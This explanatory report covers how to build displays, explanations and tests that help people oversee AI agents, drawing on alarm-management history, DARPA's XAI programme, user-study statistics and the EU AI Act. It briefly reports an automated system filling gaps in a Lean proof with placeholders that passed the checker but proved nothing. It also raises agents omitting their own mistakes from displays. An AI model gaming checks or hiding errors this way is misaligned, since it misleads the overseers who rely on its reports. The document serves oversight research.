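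Poor writing also makes the proofs harder to follow. *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) presents results that the researchers first proved with language models in May 2026. The text of those first proofs was full of "pseudo-intuitive expressions" that distracted from the argument. Before publishing, the researchers spent extra time making the proofs easier to verify, and recognised that several of the ideas had already appeared in the literature.

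*Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) reports that its researchers repeatedly told language models how to present their proofs, but the drafts remained hard to read. The researchers eventually wrote most of the explanation themselves, though they still used AI to navigate the Lean version.

In a lecture in the summer of 2026, Tao divided mathematical work into five stages: producing a proof, verifying it, explaining it, absorbing it as a community, and making it part of theory and teaching. He argued that AI and Lean speed up the first two stages but can't manage the other three alone. The Riemann proof only partly fits this view. AI made the proof much shorter and helped people write guides to it within days, so it can help with explanation. However, people still need to review those guides, and it is too early to know which ideas will reach students.

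### Models that teach and new words for their ideas

Schut and colleagues suggest letting grandmasters try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it responds, much as a student can ask a teacher about a written explanation they don't understand. In the bishop puzzle, a player could move straight to e3, try the queen sacrifice and watch it fail. This might teach the purpose of the pawn's advance better than a list of correct moves, but the study didn't test it.

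Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) developed the idea for language models in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. They propose that a model should keep track of what a person understands and use this to decide what to explain next. Some mathematicians already do a simple version of this. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales asks an AI system for the new ideas and overall picture of a proof, then tries to fill in the details himself. Kim and colleagues accept that this kind of teaching depends on a cooperative model and is less suitable when the model may be deceptive.

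A model's concepts may also have no human names. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in existing words will make a new concept sound like an old one. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose inventing words for such concepts. They add a new word to a model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. In one test, putting the new word in a request controlled the length of the model's answer.

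In later experiments, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to describe what their new words meant, then replaced each word with its description and checked whether the model still behaved the same way. Some descriptions worked even though they seemed, to people, unrelated to the concept. A word can therefore reliably affect a model without meaning anything to a person. These experiments measured the models' behaviour, so they don't show whether new words help people learn. A test could follow the AlphaZero design and compare players who study only examples with players who also have a name for each concept.

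### Relying on results nobody understands

*Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) argues that institutions may come to depend on systems whose reasoning nobody can examine. Park sees understanding as a skill that a community must maintain through training. If universities stop training mathematicians because machines can prove theorems, books and proofs will remain, but fewer people will be able to use them or notice when something is wrong.

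Park's main example is OpenAI's disproof, in May 2026, of a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians published a companion paper on the same day, after verifying, simplifying and improving the argument. One later attempt to write the disproof in Lean failed because Lean's library lacked some of the necessary theory, and the automated system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing. Another team completed a Lean version by assuming the two deepest results without proof. In both cases, somebody had to know the mathematics to see what the check had established.

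Park is a mathematician arguing for more spending on mathematics. People have also always relied on things they don't understand, and passengers don't need to know how an aircraft stays in the air as long as some engineers do. Park's argument is stronger for fields where no such specialists are left. Experts made sense of the Jacobian counterexample within days because they already knew the relevant geometry. That would be unlikely in a field that had stopped training experts.

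This would be harder in other fields than in mathematics. Hindustan Times notes that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean, so software can't certify an answer that nobody can explain. Park proposes that AI systems involved in important decisions should state their main claims in a form that software can check. For instance, a hospital could ask for a proof that a dose keeps a drug's blood level below a safe limit. A doctor would still have to judge whether the equations in the proof describe the patient.

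## Why might this design work take years, and could AI shorten it?

No study has directly measured how long it takes to develop displays, summaries and explanations that help people oversee AI systems. "Years" is a judgement based on how long similar work took in other fields and how slow it is to test designs with real people. It covers both finding designs that work reliably and getting organisations to use them. Improving a single product can be much quicker, and AI may speed up parts of this broader work.

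### From alarm floods to alarm standards

Control-room operators faced a similar mismatch on 28 March 1979, when a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and the reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that over 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and that operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind. A light on the panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed.

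The firm that designed the plant had already recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. An operator had complained about the control room in 1978, and the utility did nothing. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that at least 52 alarms were always lit.

General guidance took another 20 years. In 1994, two operators at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion, according to Process Online's *Alarming discoveries*. EEMUA, an association of companies that own and run industrial equipment, published the first systematic guide in 1999. The International Society of Automation followed with a US standard, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2009). An international standard came out in 2014, and BSI's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2023) is the British edition of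 its latest revision.

Even then, alarm floods continued. In September 2022, a fire killed two workers at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2024) counted 3,712 alarms at one control desk in the 12 hours around the fire. At 6:10 p.m. an alarm warned that liquid was filling a drum meant for gas. The desk received 55 alarms over the next few minutes, and nobody radioed the workers outside until 6:17. The most frequent alarm that evening concerned the flow into that drum and once sounded 22 times in a minute. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

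The refinery had usually met the industry's target for alarm floods. A common definition of a flood is more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes, and the ISA standard recommends that a system spend less than about 1% of its time in that state, measured over at least 30 days. That is about 7.2 hours in a 30-day month, so an operator could spend almost a whole shift in a flood without the site missing its target. Forty-five years after Three Mile Island, the CSB asked ISA to add targets for individual floods.

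This history is better evidence that companies adopt good designs slowly than that such designs are hard to invent or need decades of research. Engineers knew about the problem before 1979, and much of the delay came from companies that didn't act on it. The Toledo refinery also had some of the recommended tools, including priority colours and a way to hide alarms temporarily. An operator had used that feature to hide two warnings about the vessel that was overflowing into the drum. Fixing one known system can also take years, as it did with the F-35's data fusion.

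*Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the UK's workplace safety regulator (HSE), includes the principle that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. An AI agent's warning that it is "72% confident" about an invoice doesn't meet this standard unless the bookkeeper knows what to do about it.

### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to speed up work on explanations with a programme for it. It planned the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, a collection of explainable AI software. Some teams built explainable models and displays, while others studied the psychology of explanation. The programme tested the results on data analysis and autonomous machines.

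The leaders of DARPA's explainable AI program wanted users to understand AI systems and trust them appropriately (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*). In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2017) listed the questions a user should be able to answer, including "When do you fail?", "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?"

By 2021 the programme's user studies had involved 12,700 participants, according to Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation by the programme's manager. Researchers supervised about 1,900 of them, while the rest worked through the studies alone, mostly online. Turek's main conclusions were:

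- Users prefer decisions that come with explanations.
- Explanations improve performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need the help.
- Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and are particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The effort of interpreting an explanation can make people perform worse.
- Results can change over time.
- Letting users give the system advice, such as a driving rule it has missed, increases their trust more than explanations alone.

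The points about difficulty and effort have held up well, because Vasconcelos and colleagues later found the same pattern with mazes. The claim about wrong answers is less certain, because Bansal and colleagues found the opposite on two of their three tasks. Turek's presentation gives no effect sizes for its six conclusions, and two of them are about what people like or trust rather than how well they perform.

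The programme's own psychology team had wanted stronger evidence. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues recommended that researchers measure how well the person and the machine perform together. They also asked researchers to report participants, instructions and comparison groups more fully, as experimental psychologists do. A year after the programme ended, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) still found that new methods were appearing faster than researchers could settle debates about them, and called for standard measures and experiments.

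Four years of funding produced many methods and some useful findings, but no display that designers could adopt with confidence. The technology also changed. Turek's examples were mostly systems that recognised images or drove cars, and ChatGPT appeared the year after the programme ended.

### Easier tests can give the wrong answer

A designer can measure a display's loading time or the length of its text in an afternoon. To find out whether the display helps anyone catch a mistake, the designer has to test it with people making decisions. Such tests are expensive, so researchers often substitute a proxy task that is easier to run and should give a similar result, such as asking people to predict the AI's answer or rate how much they trust it.

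*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested both shortcuts. Participants saw 24 pictures of meals and a simulated AI's reasons for judging whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal. Some explanations showed four similar meals, and others listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. The AI was right 75% of the time. In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In another, 102 people made the decision themselves, 65 of them with the AI's recommendation and both kinds of explanation.

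| | Predicting the AI's decision | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the ingredient lists | 38% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, with ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

In the real task, people were much better at overruling a wrong recommendation when they saw similar meals, but most of them preferred and trusted the ingredient lists. A company that chose its display by user ratings would have chosen the worse one. Accuracy on the prediction task did not reveal the difference. People doing that task did prefer the better display, but a designer could not have known to rely on that result.

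Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but in the real task they can skip it and accept the recommendation. This difference also limits what researchers can learn by asking people to predict an agent's next action.

Even the way researchers observe people can change the result. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud during the real task, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention.

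Other researchers have run into the same problems. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes a project that designed two rounds of studies on how to present explanations. The researchers realised only when they analysed the data that they had wrongly assumed participants would read every explanation in detail. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) reports on tools for matching scientific papers with reviewers. Most participants who saw highlighted text found it helpful, and explanations made users more confident, but their decisions were statistically worse.

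### How many people a test needs

Suppose people catch 60% of an agent's errors with the current display, and a new display might raise this to 70%. Each participant judges one wrong output, using one of the displays. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (the power of the test), and no more than a 5% chance of finding a difference if there is none. A standard formula for the number of people per display is

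n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.7 and p̄ is their average, 0.65. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% significance level and 80% power. The result is about 356 people per display, or 712 in all. Each of the Microsoft studies of agent traces had 12.

The number depends heavily on the size of the improvement:

| Errors caught, old and new display | People per display |
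|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 82 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,471 |

Detecting an improvement half as large takes roughly four times as many participants, because the sample-size formula squares the difference. Several small improvements might add up to a large one, but each would need a big study to confirm it.

Researchers can reduce the number of participants by having each person judge several outputs. The reduction is smaller than it seems, because someone who misses one error is more likely to miss the next. If each person judges ten wrong outputs and the correlation between their results is 0.2, the study needs about 100 people per display, instead of the 36 it would need if the results were independent. Participants may also become more alert after seeing so many errors.

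Researchers can recruit this many online workers within days, but those workers may not resemble the people who will use the display. AIhub describes a study with fraud analysts, who had to take time away from their regular work to participate. A hospital would have similar trouble finding 712 doctors for a study.

Waiting for natural errors would take even longer than planting known ones. If an agent gets 2% of its outputs wrong, it would have to produce about 17,800 outputs to make 356 errors, and somebody would have to find the errors that users missed.

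### Different users, changing models

A result for one group of users may not apply to another. Turek's presentation distinguishes developers, who want fine detail so they can improve the system, from users who need help with a decision and regulators who need to know whether decisions meet the rules. The bookkeeper, the firm's auditor and the engineer who maintains the agent might each need a different view of the same 41 changes. Testing two displays separately on these three groups, with 356 people per display in each group, would take 2,136 people. Showing that an improvement is 10 percentage points larger in one group than in another takes about four times as many people as showing an average improvement of that size.

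Designers also often join a project too late. For *From Research to UX Practice*, Muralikumar (2025) interviewed 14 designers and researchers who specialise in how people use products. They said they had little information about the AI model and joined after colleagues had made the main decisions. The work is also difficult because designers can't fully predict how a model will behave or list everything it might produce. The participants wanted a place to try real models and outputs while they were still sketching a design.

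Models also change while researchers are studying them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 less than three months after Fable 5. At that pace, a developer would release three newer models during a study that took nine months from planning to publication.

New models make some findings out of date faster than others. Buçinca and colleagues used a simulated AI with planned errors, so their findings about people don't depend on any particular model. A display that helps a bookkeeper compare two invoices will probably still help with next year's agent, but a warning that the agent misreads handwritten amounts may be out of date within months. A better agent may also make rarer and subtler mistakes, which a display tested on obvious ones might not help people catch.

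### What designers can do now

Some improvements don't have to wait for large studies. Husain (2026), who advises companies on testing AI products, argues in *"It's Hard to Eval" Is a Product Smell* that developers can make AI output easier to check by using well-established design principles. Husain recommends watching how experts check similar work and then building those checks into the product.

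One invented example is an agent that answers questions about a company's finances. If it reports only that net revenue was $4.21 million, the user has to redo the work to check the figure. In Husain's redesign, the agent also shows how it defined net revenue, which earlier analysis it adapted, and what it could not verify. Here, it could not verify customer returns, which it had estimated because the real figures had not yet loaded.

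Another product wrote medical reports of 50 pages or more for injury claims. Husain advised its founder to have the software first list the important facts, with links to the records, and point out contradictions. A doctor would resolve the contradictions before the software drafted the report. This follows the same principle as showing the radar and camera readings separately.

These designs are sensible, and a small team could build them in weeks. But Husain presents them as sketches and doesn't report how many errors users caught with them. The list of assumptions in the Microsoft agent study was based on a similar idea, and the interface that included it didn't clearly improve people's judgements.

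### Displays and experiments made by AI

AI could shorten the work further. A language model can write a simple working display in minutes, so a designer can try dozens of ideas in the time it once took to build one. It could also generate a display for each user on demand. The bookkeeper might ask for the 41 changes grouped by cause, with the two invoices beside each correction, while the auditor asks for a list of changes above £1,000. Nobody would then have to find one display that suits everyone.

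But if everyone sees a different display, researchers can't learn much about one display by testing another. They would have to test the system that generates the displays, using a wide range of users and tasks. The bookkeeper also has to know what to ask for, and an agent that designs the display for its own work can leave out its mistakes. One compromise is to fix the layout and have AI fill it in. People could test the layout once, and ordinary software could check that every change in the ledger appears in it.

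AI could also run the experiments by proposing displays, assigning users to them at random, planting errors and analysing the results. A developer with millions of users could quickly find 712 of them, and Anthropic has already tested permission prompts on more than 1,000 people. The choice of what to measure would matter greatly. In the experiment with meals, for example, an AI that kept whichever display users rated most highly would have chosen the ingredient lists.

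Some questions would still take time to answer, however fast the software worked. Finding out whether reviewers pay less attention after six months takes six months, and a study of whether people lose skills might take years. Researchers could run many such studies at once, but that wouldn't make any of them finish sooner.

### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

AI would save the most time by replacing the people in the tests. A language model can play a user with a particular goal and background. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) describes several systems that work this way. UXAgent has simulated users carry out tasks on web pages, and AgentA/B uses them to compare two versions of a page. AgentA/B's results suggest that simulated users can detect improvements between versions, in tests that are easy to repeat and expand. However, the review concludes that existing approaches are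 not based on data from diverse real people. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that few studies have directly compared simulated users with real ones.

Two studies from 2026 made such comparisons with τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer-service requests. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Tests with simulated users underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

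*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators behaved more alike than people did and were more cooperative. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. They also often rated the agent more favourably than people did. The researchers still consider simulators valuable for quick experiments and broad comparisons of models, but recommend confirming any claim about real users with people.

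A bias of 9 points would be serious when looking for a 10-point improvement, and adding more simulated users wouldn't remove it. Some of the bias might cancel out if the same simulator tested both displays. But simulated users object too rarely, and a good oversight display should make people object when something is wrong.

These studies tested customers, and simulating someone who reviews an agent's work may be harder. A language model can read a long trace in seconds and doesn't get bored after 50 permission prompts, so it could miss the problems that make a display hard for a person to use. Developers could train it to copy people's mistakes, but they would first need records of real people reviewing real work.

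Simulated users would still help discard poor designs. Testing 40 displays on 356 people each would take 14,240 people. If simulated users could narrow the displays to the best two, the final comparison would need only 712 people. But they might discard a display that only human reviewers need, such as one that breaks a long trace into a few familiar steps.

### The European deadline

Some developers will have to make their systems understandable before researchers have settled these questions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and lending. Developers must enable the people overseeing these systems to understand their relevant capacities and limits and to notice when they malfunction. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop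 the system. The law requires this only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to systems in listed high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date would apply to a system that scores loan applicants. The later date would probably apply to the hospital's dosing system, since software that guides treatment usually counts as a medical device.

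As of December 2026, a lender therefore has about a year to prepare. That is enough time to build a display, plant errors in a sample of applications and compare how real loan officers do with a few versions, but not to find out whether those officers will still be checking carefully after several years with the system.
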